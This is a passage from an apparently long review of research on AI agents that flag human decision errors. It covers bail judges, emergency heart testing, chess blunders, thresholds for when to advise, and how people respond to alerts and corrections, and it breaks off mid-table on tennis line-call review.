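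In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates assume that courts follow the algorithm exactly. They suggest that judges as a group make many mistakes, but do not show which judges make them.

### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

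An untested patient has no test result, just as a detained defendant has no record of returning to court, but the patient's later health can provide some of the missing information. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this information in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital. They trained a model on tested patients to predict whether testing would find a blocked heart artery and lead to treatment. They used its predictions to find groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what had happened to those patients instead of assuming the predictions were correct.

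Unnecessary tests were fairly easy to find because the results were available. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1 percent had a blockage that led to treatment, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for what is worth paying.

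Missed tests were harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38 percent of the patients in the highest predicted-risk group. If the model had been right about the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have found 2,738 more blockages, about ten times as many as the doctors found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. The doctors had information that the model lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added the available ECGs to the model, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients who had one. A flagging agent that relied on the original model would have raised many false alarms.

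The researchers therefore looked for deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after each visit. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 percent. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6 percent had such an event. This group was only 0.15 percent of all untested patients, but other groups were also above 2 percent.

The doctors seem to have overlooked the danger to at least some of these patients. If they had noticed it but thought a patient was too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3 percent had a serious event.

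The most convincing evidence comes from differences between hospital shifts. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and a patient's shift depended largely on when they arrived. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who came during the shifts that tested least. Patients on average didn't clearly benefit from arriving during a shift that tested more. The result for high-risk patients supports testing more of them, though it doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong.

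Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found a likely reason for the mistakes. A model with 49 variables predicted the doctors' decisions best, but the best model of the test results used 224. Doctors seem to use the main warning signs fairly well but overlook many weaker ones that matter in combination. They also put too much weight on typical symptoms such as chest pain. A flagging agent could be most useful for patients who lack the typical symptoms but have many of the weaker signs.

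### Testing one judge at a time

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out which assumptions are needed to show that a particular judge makes systematic mistakes. Without them, nobody can show this, because any pattern of decisions could be reasonable if the judge's priorities may depend on every detail of a case, or if detained defendants might have behaved in any way at all if released.

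Rambachan's test therefore makes two assumptions. The first is that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, affect how much the judge minds detaining someone. Other facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter only as evidence of risk. The second is that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so the records of lenient judges can be used to set an upper limit on how badly the people detained by a stricter judge could have behaved if released.

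Suppose a judge releases some defendants with a history of missed court dates, and 40 percent of them fail to appear. The judge also detains some defendants of the same race and age who have no such history. Based on the records of more lenient judges, at most 25 percent of the detained group would have failed to appear, so the judge has misjudged which group is riskier. The judge's private information about individual defendants cannot explain this error, because the judge had already used that information to select the people in both groups.

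Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Five to eight of them (20 to 32 percent) failed, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to affect the judges' priorities. These figures account for the chance failures expected when researchers run many tests. They are minimum estimates because a judge can pass and still make mistakes.

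The largest mistakes all involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. The judges who failed the test did not distinguish enough between these extremes, but their decisions about defendants in the middle were consistent with accurate predictions. Rambachan estimates that replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's only at the extremes would do no harm and could improve results by up to 20 percent. Replacing all their decisions could make results up to 25 percent worse, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against unnecessary detention. This suggests that a flagging agent for judges should concentrate on the extremes.

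### What the person may know or value

What looks like a human mistake may have had a good reason that is missing from the data. Rambachan's test allows for a judge who knows more about a defendant's risk than the records show, but not for unrecorded facts that change what the judge wants to achieve.

Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. A defendant raising small children alone might be more likely to miss a court date, but a judge might also think detention would do more harm in this case. The judge could predict the risk correctly and still choose release. If there were many such cases, the test would count the judge's priorities as a prediction mistake.

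Kleinberg and colleagues tried to answer a related objection, that judges may care about violent crime or racial inequality as well as overall crime. They found that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime they studied while reducing racial disparities. This makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing one of these other goals, but it doesn't rule out goals that nobody recorded.

Judges who have extra information also don't always use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. A flagging agent should not assume that a judge who disagrees with it has information it lacks, but it should not treat every disagreement as a mistake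 either, because some judges did no worse than the algorithm.

### Which chess positions lead to mistakes

An AI can also try to predict a mistake before the person decides. A warning at that point might lead a chess player to slow down, or a hospital to ask for a second opinion.

Anderson and colleagues used 24.6 million decisions from an online chess server to study how the difficulty of the position, the players' skill and the time left on the clock affect the likelihood of a mistake. Their main measure of difficulty is the "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a position has 20 legal moves and 14 of them throw away the win, its blunder potential is 0.7, and a player who moved at random would blunder 70 percent of the time.

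Real players do much better than that. A simple formula roughly describes how often they blunder:

blunder rate = *b* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*b*)

Here *b* is the blunder potential, and *c* is how many times likelier the player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the online players and about 100 for a separate group of leading tournament players. The formula then gives these blunder rates:

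| Blunder potential | Online players | Leading tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The difficulty of a position can affect blunders more than the player's skill does. In actual games, elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Among online players, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential had a larger effect on how often they blundered than a 600-point difference in rating, which is large enough that the stronger player will almost always win.

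The researchers then trained models to predict whether a player would blunder. Half the moves in the data were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In a further test, they kept the position the same and compared only the players and their clocks.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy across many positions | Accuracy within the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 75% | (same for everyone) |
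| Skill | 55% | 62% |
| Time | 53% | 54% |
| All of the above | 75% | 63% |

Adding skill and time to a model that already included difficulty did not improve its accuracy across many positions. Skill was more useful when the position stayed the same, so the results do not mean that skill is unimportant. A rating reflects many games, and a small advantage on each move can add up to a large one over a game. The results come from positions with few pieces left in very fast games, so other kinds of decisions may depend more on skill or time.

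In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers could not explain why. Players also blundered more often when they spent longer on a move, probably because they slowed down when unsure. An agent that flags mistakes could therefore treat hesitation as a sign of difficulty.

People are not especially good at predicting such mistakes. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and picked the one where the player had blundered. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the model. But the model had a large advantage because it was given the blunder potential, which comes from the tablebase. No comparable table exists for medical treatments, so a medical flagging agent would have to estimate difficulty another way.

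### Why most warnings can be wrong

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues built a blunder predictor alongside Maia. It is a neural network trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, labeled using Stockfish, and it can make predictions without a tablebase. On a balanced test set, it was right 67.7 percent of the time when given only the position and 71.7 percent when also given information such as the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's evaluation of the position.

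A related network predicted whether more than 10 percent of players would blunder in a given position. It was right 76.9 percent of the time, again on a balanced test set. The researchers suggest that this task is easier because grouping many decisions reduces noise. However, the method only works for positions that many people have faced, which mostly occur early or late in a game.

An accuracy of 71.7 percent may sound good enough for a practical warning system. But half the moves in the test were blunders, and real players blunder much less often. Suppose that 5 percent of moves are blunders, and that the predictor is right 71.7 percent of the time on blunders and non-blunders alike. In 1,000 moves, it would produce these results:

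| | Blunders | Other moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 269 | 305 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 681 | 695 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 305 flags are correct, about 12 percent. The predictor catches most blunders, but there are so many other moves that even a modest error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

The flags could still help a coach choose which positions to review with a student, because a flagged move is almost six times as likely to be a blunder as an unflagged one (12 percent against 2 percent). But if they were used as warnings during a game, about seven in eight would be wrong. For half the flags to be correct with 36 blunders still caught, the predictor could wrongly flag only 36 of the 950 other moves, or just under 4 percent, instead of 28 percent. Builders can reduce false alarms by flagging only the moves with the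 highest predicted risk, but they will then miss more blunders. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The problem gets worse as mistakes or bad outcomes become rarer. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, 1.1 percent of the eligible untested patients had a serious event within 30 days. If a predictor were right for 71.7 percent of the patients who would have such an event and 71.7 percent of those who would not, fewer than 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

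A chess program can avoid most of these false alarms by checking the move a player proposes instead of predicting whether the player will blunder. In medicine, waiting for the doctor's decision helps less, because it can still be hard to tell whether that decision is wrong.

### Finding the decision that caused a bad result

Many bad results follow from a series of decisions, and people may blame the wrong one. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each of 26 players had five aircraft to use over seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. Neither adviser was always right, and players saw their final score only after the game.

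The timing of the defense had the largest effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later but defended the same way. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players had trouble working out which decisions had caused the bad result.

The study was small, and the researchers inferred what players blamed from what the players changed. They had also asked players about the advisers' mistakes but did not analyze the answers. Some players may have understood that defense mattered but wanted to try a different attack. It is also uncertain whether the strategy the researchers treated as best was optimal, because they identified it from the scores in these games and did not prove it.

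Even so, builders who train a flagging agent on outcomes face the same difficulty. If a patient dies after five treatment decisions and only one was wrong, labeling all five as mistakes would teach the AI to flag the four good ones too. Asking the doctor which decision was wrong may not help much if doctors misplace blame, as these players seem to have. In chess, an engine can evaluate the position before and after each move, so it can find the losing move even when checkmate comes much later.

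## Deciding when to speak and when to stay silent

Even a flagging agent that accurately estimates the chance of a mistake needs an advising policy, a rule for when to speak and when to stay silent. The simplest policy compares the benefit of a flag when the person is wrong with the harm it does when the person is right.

### The flagging threshold

Suppose a flag that corrects an error brings a benefit B. A flag costs C if the person was right all along, perhaps because they spend a minute rechecking a sound decision. People ignore some flags, so let h be the probability that the person heeds a correct one. If p is the chance that the decision is wrong, then on average:

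gain from flagging = p × h × B − (1 − p) × C

The agent should flag when this gain is above zero. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (hB + C)

For example, let B = 10 and C = 1, so that correcting an error does ten times as much good as an unneeded flag does harm. If the person heeds every correct flag (h = 1), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the person heeds only half of them (h = 0.5), it rises to 1/6, or about 17 percent. An agent should therefore speak less often to someone who tends to ignore it, because an unneeded flag does just as much harm but a correct one is less likely to help.

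The value of h can determine whether a warning system is worth using. In the earlier example of a blunder predictor, 36 of 305 flags were correct. With h = 1, the correct flags bring a benefit of 360 and the 269 false alarms subtract 269, for a net gain of 91. With h = 0.5, the benefit falls to 180, and the result is a net loss of 89.

The loss from an unneeded flag, C, can be much larger than a minute of lost time, because the flag can also lead someone to abandon a good decision. Suppose it wastes time worth 1 and makes the person abandon a good decision one time in five, at a loss of 10. Then C is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and the threshold with h = 1 is about 23 percent. For someone who obeys every flag, C is 11 and the threshold is 52 percent, so the agent should be more cautious about flagging.

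The rule also needs a realistic value of p. The Maia team's blunder predictor learned from data in which about 40 percent of the moves were blunders, far more than in real games. Unless its builders corrected for this, its estimates would be too high for ordinary play and the agent would flag too often.

Rules like this have been around for decades. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) discuss a version by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, which requires designers to know how users respond to an intervention and how much it bothers them. Gori and colleagues also point out that Horvitz's version counts only immediate benefits and drawbacks. A flag that seems worthwhile now may make the person less likely to listen later.

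### A policy learned from people's predictions

Builders can also use data to train a policy for when to advise. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) does this for bail decisions. It starts from an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk, then always saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 36 percent of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's estimate worse in about a third of those cases, so staying silent in them would have helped.

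Noti and Chen's system has two parts. A risk algorithm, trained on 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. A separate advising policy determines whether to show that estimate. They trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help. They labeled each prediction "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what actually happened, and "do not advise" otherwise. A third of the predictions got the "advise" label. To get more examples, they added copies of the cases with slightly different ages and simulated further human predictions.

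The policy is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are the defendant's description (excluding race and gender), the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate. Noti and Chen set its cutoff at 0.42 so that it would advise in about a third of the training cases. The threshold formula gives the same cutoff if a correct flag does about 1.4 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm (hB = 1.4C), though they did not choose the number by weighing good against harm.

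They then recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person estimated the risk of 50 defendants, which made 54,800 predictions in total. Everyone gave an estimate of their own first, and what happened next depended on which of five conditions they were in:

- With no advice, they moved on to the next defendant.
- With constant advice, they always saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.
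- With random advice, they saw it in randomly chosen cases.
- With the learned policy, they saw it when the policy predicted that it would be more accurate than their own.
- With the perfect policy, they saw it exactly when it was more accurate. This required knowing the outcome in advance, so no real system could do it.

Noti and Chen scored each prediction in two ways, both based on its error. The error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. In the last two columns of the table, an estimate above 30 percent counts as "high risk".

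| Condition | Linear score | Quadratic score | Violators rated low risk | Non-violators rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.560 | 0.719 | 36% | 53% |
| Constant advice | 0.578 | 0.770 | 42% | 38% |
| Random advice | 0.578 | 0.755 | 44% | 39% |
| Learned policy | 0.622 | 0.781 | 51% | 23% |
| Perfect policy | 0.653 | 0.825 | 38% | 20% |

The learned policy correctly chose whether to advise in 74.1 percent of cases. Advising was the correct choice in 42.0 percent of cases in the group that always received advice, and staying silent was correct in 52.5 percent of cases in the group that never received it. These groups are not quite comparable, because people's first estimates differed between conditions. In the group with the learned policy, the person's first estimate was at least as good as the algorithm's 62.5 percent of the time, so never advising would have been correct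 about 12 points less often than the learned policy was. About a third of the advice the policy gave was still unhelpful, and it stayed silent in about a third of the cases where advice would have been better.

### How much better were the predictions?

The learned policy beats constant advice by 0.622 to 0.578 on the linear score, but by only 0.011 on the quadratic score. The linear score rewards overconfidence. If a defendant's true risk is 30 percent, a prediction of 30 percent gets an average linear score of 0.58, while a prediction of zero gets 0.70. On the quadratic score, the accurate prediction gets 0.79 and the prediction of zero gets 0.70. The quadratic score is the fairer measure of how well participants did, both because it favors the accurate prediction and because Noti and Chen based participants' bonuses on it.

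The group with the learned policy scored no higher than someone could by giving the same answer every time. Noti and Chen report that violators made up 32.6 percent of their data. Someone who always answered "zero" would therefore get a linear score of about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment, including the one with the perfect policy. Someone who always answered "30 percent" would get a quadratic score of about 0.78, the same as the group with the learned policy. The algorithm alone scored 0.80. People did better with the learned policy than with constant advice, but they were still not good at this task.

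The learned policy also changed which mistakes people made. At the same rate of violations, 1,000 defendants would include 326 violators. People with the learned policy would rate about 31 more of these violators as low risk than people with constant advice would, and about 102 fewer of the other defendants as high risk. If missing a violator is more than about three times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk, the learned policy made things worse. Its training could not take into account how bad each mistake is, because the labels recorded only which estimate was closer to the outcome.

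People were far more willing to follow advice that came only some of the time. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they adopted the algorithm's number exactly in 74 percent of cases with the learned policy and 68 percent with random advice, but only 31 percent with constant advice. Noti and Chen suggest that advice seems more valuable when it is scarce. Within the random group, people who received less advice followed it more often, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). However, the system also stayed silent whenever a person in this group already agreed with the algorithm, so those who received less advice may have been people whose own estimates matched the algorithm's more often.

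The learned policy's messages also told people that their estimate was likely to have a high error and advised them to "improve" it, while the random messages only stated the algorithm's estimate. Some of the difference in scores between the groups could come from this wording instead of the timing.

Constant advice also made people less likely to predict a risk of zero, which the algorithm never did. People who saw its estimate every time chose zero in 2 percent of their first estimates, compared with 11 percent in both the group without advice and the group with the learned policy. People's predictions of zero had been more accurate than their other predictions, so constant advice can lead people to stop making judgments they were good at.

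### Planning for attention that wears out

The threshold formula treats h as fixed, but people may stop listening to an agent that often tells them what they already know. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model h as changing with every piece of advice. Redundant advice lowers h by 30 percent of its current value, while advice that corrects an error closes 30 percent of the gap between h and 1. If h starts at 0.8, one redundant piece of advice lowers it to 0.56, and one that corrects an error raises it to 0.86.

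We can now calculate the loss from an unneeded flag. Suppose the person has a 70 percent chance of being wrong in the next case. Before the redundant flag, advice would have corrected an error with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After it, the probability is 0.7 × 0.56 ≈ 0.39. If correcting an error is worth 10, the redundant flag lowers the expected value of advice by about 1.7 in that next case alone, in addition to the time it wasted.

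Steyvers and Mayer's agent cannot observe h directly, so it estimates h from the person's past results. It then plans several steps ahead to decide whether to give advice. In one simulation, the person was always right on familiar tasks and right 30 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds alternated in blocks of 20. The person made 91 percent of decisions correctly with the planning agent, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with no advice.

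This comparison doesn't show that planning was necessary, because the person never erred on familiar tasks and the ordinary threshold would also have kept the agent silent there. In a harder test, the person was right 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks. The planning agent still held back on those tasks, even though its advice was always correct and carried no penalty, and it did better than constant advice, 82.5 to 80.6 percent. When the person was right only 80 percent of the time, the agent spoke in every case.

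Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people. The model assumes that the AI is never wrong and that people can tell whether they would have been right without it. In real work they often can't, and someone who wrongly believes they would have caught an error themselves may lose interest in an AI that has just helped them.

### Advice the person can carry out

An agent that flags a mistake and suggests a replacement has to consider what the person will do next. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) uses a small example to show that the best action can be bad advice. The user first goes left or right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where one option earns 1 and the other loses 1.

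The best plan is to go right and then pick the good option, for a reward of 1. But this user, left alone, goes left at the start and would choose at random later, so going right is a gamble. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability *a*, an assistant that always suggests the best action produces an average reward of:

(1 − *a*)/2 + *a*²

With *a* = 0.8, this is 0.74, better than the 0.5 the user gets alone. With *a* = 0.4, it is 0.46, worse than working alone. The assistant helps only if the user accepts more than half its suggestions, because otherwise it leads people into a situation they then handle badly. The beginner who follows an engine's pawn move and misses the second threat has the same problem.

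Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do if they reject it. It starts with a range of possibilities and updates them each time the user accepts or rejects a suggestion. In simulations where users crossed a grid and accepted at most 30 percent of suggestions, it did better than an assistant that always suggested the best action. Its worst errors came from greatly overestimating how likely users were to accept suggestions. When simulated users became less willing to listen over time, the assistant saved its suggestions for the points that mattered most. The tests used a toy environment and no human users.

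### Choosing the form of help

An AI partner can also offer help that falls between silence and a full recommendation. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained policies to choose among four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals the recommendation. Participants had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to be more flexible.

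The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen forms of help and recorded the results. They then used reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, to find the best form of help in each of 64 situations. Each situation included how much the participant already knew, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and how much the participant enjoyed effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"). The researchers trained one set of policies to promote correct immediate decisions and another to promote correct answers on later questions without help.

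In an experiment with 316 people, the accuracy policies led to better decisions than giving everyone a recommendation and explanation every time. With them, participants high in need for cognition got 75 percent right, compared with 59 percent for people alone and 71 percent for the AI alone. In a second experiment with 964 people, the accuracy policies also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help.

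But the researchers gave the policy data on whether the AI was right in each case, which no real system would have. The policy mostly showed the recommendation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. Because there were only two options, an AI with that data could be right every time by switching its answer whenever it was wrong. The 71 percent is therefore too low a baseline, and the result shows how much good timing could achieve rather than how much a real agent would.

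Learning was harder to improve. People low in need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy in the first experiment, but not in the second. Even in the first, they learned no more under the learning policy than under constant recommendations with explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also found that these people seldom asked for help when it was available on request, so an agent that stays silent until asked may do little for them.

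### Prompting a team

A flag can also address a misunderstanding between people, even if each person's plan would be sensible by itself. Suppose two movers have to lift every box together, and each walks toward a different one. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built an AI coach that looks for such conflicts. It learned from the recorded play of 40 people how they act when they have a particular goal in mind. During a task, it uses each teammate's movements to infer their current goal, then estimates the team's score if they continue and the score if they shared the best plan. It speaks when:

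score with the best shared plan − expected score now > cost of interrupting + safety margin

This rule works like the flagging threshold, but it uses the size of the expected loss instead of the chance of error. In the moving task, where the score depended on speed, Seo and colleagues set the cost at one time step and the margin at five. In a flood rescue task, they set the cost at zero because they considered a short pause trivial compared with saving a life.

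Sixty people took part in a test of the coach, each paired with a simulated robot. In the moving task, teams with the coach scored 90.8 on average, after subtracting a penalty for interruptions, and teams without it scored 78.6. In the flood task, teams with the coach rescued an average of 6.1 of the 7 victims, compared with 5.3 for teams without it. The coach spoke only about four times per moving task and twice per flood task.

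The coach saw the whole map, while each participant saw only a small part of it, so some of the benefit probably came from this extra information. The study had no group with a coach that spoke constantly or at random times. It therefore shows that a few well-informed prompts can help a team, but not how much their timing contributed.

### Before, during or after the decision

Advice given before a decision can prevent a mistake, and it may be the only option when someone has to act at once, but it requires the AI to predict what the person will do. Suppose players blunder 5 percent of the time in a certain chess position. With B = 10, C = 1 and h = 1, this is below the 9 percent threshold, so the AI should say nothing, even though some players will blunder. If it instead waits for the player to propose a move and checks that move, the chance of error becomes close to 0 or close to 1, so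 it can warn almost every player who is about to blunder and leave the others alone.

Early advice also gives people less reason to think for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants the AI's help alongside the case, so they could adopt its answer without forming their own. Noti and Chen had people commit to an estimate first, partly because earlier studies had found that this improved predictions. None of these experiments compared timings on the same task, so the strongest argument for waiting is that the AI has more information once the person has chosen.

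Waiting works only if there is a gap between choosing and acting. A hospital computer can hold a prescription while the doctor reconsiders, but it can't delay a surgeon's incision in the same way. In tasks like the flood rescue, people make a series of small choices without submitting a final one, so the agent has to speak while they work. The longer it watches, the more certain it can be of what they intend, but the less time they have to change course. One participant in Seo and colleagues' study complained that a suggestion "came a bit late" and wasted a few moves.

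An agent can also wait until the task is over. By then it is too late to change the decision, but a coach who reviews a finished chess game interrupts nothing and cannot talk the player out of a good move in that game. C is therefore low, and it makes sense to bring up even slightly suspicious moves.

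## How people respond to being corrected

Whether a flag is worth raising depends partly on *h*, the probability that the person heeds a correct one. Before a flag can change a decision, the person has to notice it, believe it and act on it. Suppose a doctor notices 80 percent of correct flags, believes 75 percent of those, and acts on 90 percent of the ones she believes. Then *h* is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54, and she corrects only about half of the flagged mistakes. Wrong flags go through the same steps and do the most harm when the doctor acts on them.

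### Noticing the flag

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings that come too often or are too often wrong. The best-known example is medication alerts, which hospital software displays when, for instance, a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. The doctor can usually override the alert. In a 2006 review of research on drug safety alerts, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of the alerts.

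Doctors who override most alerts may still be reading them. In the earlier chess example, only 12 percent of the blunder predictor's flags were correct, so a player who considered each one carefully should have dismissed the other 88 percent. To measure alert fatigue, researchers need to know how many of the overridden alerts were correct.

A hospital can also lower its override rate without improving any decisions. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts. The hospital then switches off one type of alert, which accounted for 500 of the alerts and 490 of the overrides. The override rate falls from 90 to 82 percent (410 of 500), but doctors lose 10 alerts they used to follow. The change is an improvement if those 10 did little good, or if doctors now pay more attention to the remaining 500 alerts, in which case they would follow more than 90 of them.

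The form of an alert also affects how people respond to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI can draw a box on the screen around possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that some doctors found the system's sound signal especially disturbing. The boxes bothered them less, though false ones could be exhausting.

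People may also assume that nothing is wrong when the AI flags nothing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when an AI was looking for polyps. If those doctors were leaving part of the search to the AI, they could miss polyps they would have found alone.

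### Believing wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how often wrong advice turns a correct judgment into an error. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

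For example, suppose the true figure is 32 percent. An expert first estimates 30, which is correct by this standard. The AI's estimate is 20, and the expert settles on 24, which is wrong. A measure called the weight of advice describes how far the expert moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 30, the AI suggests 20, and the person's final answer is 24, the weight given to the advice is (24 − 30) / (20 − 30) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. In the experiment, the AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did.

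In about 7 percent of the assessments made with the AI, experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the AI gave a wrong estimate. They still became more accurate overall. When they had little time, they made these changes no more often, but the final answers were further from the truth. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI.

The 7 percent figure could understate or overstate the AI's effect. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the share must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some experts might have changed their answers anyway, since estimates of this kind are noisy, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

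*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's readings of X-ray images before and after they saw an AI's opinion. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. These figures give a rough idea of how good an AI has to be before it helps. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the average change in accuracy is:

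13.4*q* − 4.8(1 − *q*)

This is positive when *q* is above about 26 percent. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct advice, the AI has to be right more than about 42 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a much less reliable AI, which they might not. It also treats all errors as equally bad.

Experiments may exaggerate over-reliance on AI when participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Mechanical Turk for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no over-reliance tested experts on realistic tasks, and the evidence from other studies of that kind was weaker. Experts can still over-rely on an AI in a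 task that resembles their normal work, as the pathologists did.

### Dismissing correct advice

People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow incorrect advice, but no more likely to accept correct advice.

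In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests several reasons why people overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are. They underestimate the AI even after seeing its record, and they trust advice more when they think it comes from a person. People responsible for the result also want to contribute something of their own, and approving everything the AI recommends feels wrong to them.

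People may change an answer because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked or because they trust it more than themselves. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave both reasons for revising their readings of mammograms. The two reasons were about equally common when residents changed their classification of an image, but trust in the AI was the main reason when only their confidence changed. A flag that leads a doctor to look again can help even if the AI's conclusion is wrong, while a doctor who simply trusts the AI will repeat its mistakes.

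### Acting on the flag

Someone who agrees with a flag may still not act on it if acting takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. Effort probably also matters when an AI corrects people, though the experiment didn't test this. A flag that requires a doctor to cancel an order, find a substitute and enter a new dose is easier to ignore than one that offers a suitable replacement.

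People sometimes avoid harm by not acting on a computer's mistake. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer wrongly detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in about a quarter of cases, but the error led to unnecessary drugs in only 10 percent. In another study the paper describes, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased the total number of prescribing errors.

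### Tennis umpires under review

People may also decide differently because they expect someone to check their decisions. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues studied this in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), using professional tennis, where electronic review began in 2006. Officials first call a ball "in" or "out" without help. A player can then challenge the call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows on a large screen where the ball landed. If the officials were wrong, the system's result replaces their call. Unlike most of the flags discussed so far, this correction leaves the officials no choice about the final decision.

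Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls. Almog and colleagues could therefore measure officials' mistakes with and without review, including mistakes that nobody challenged. They used 109 men's singles matches from before challenges were allowed and 589 from after. The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

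| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
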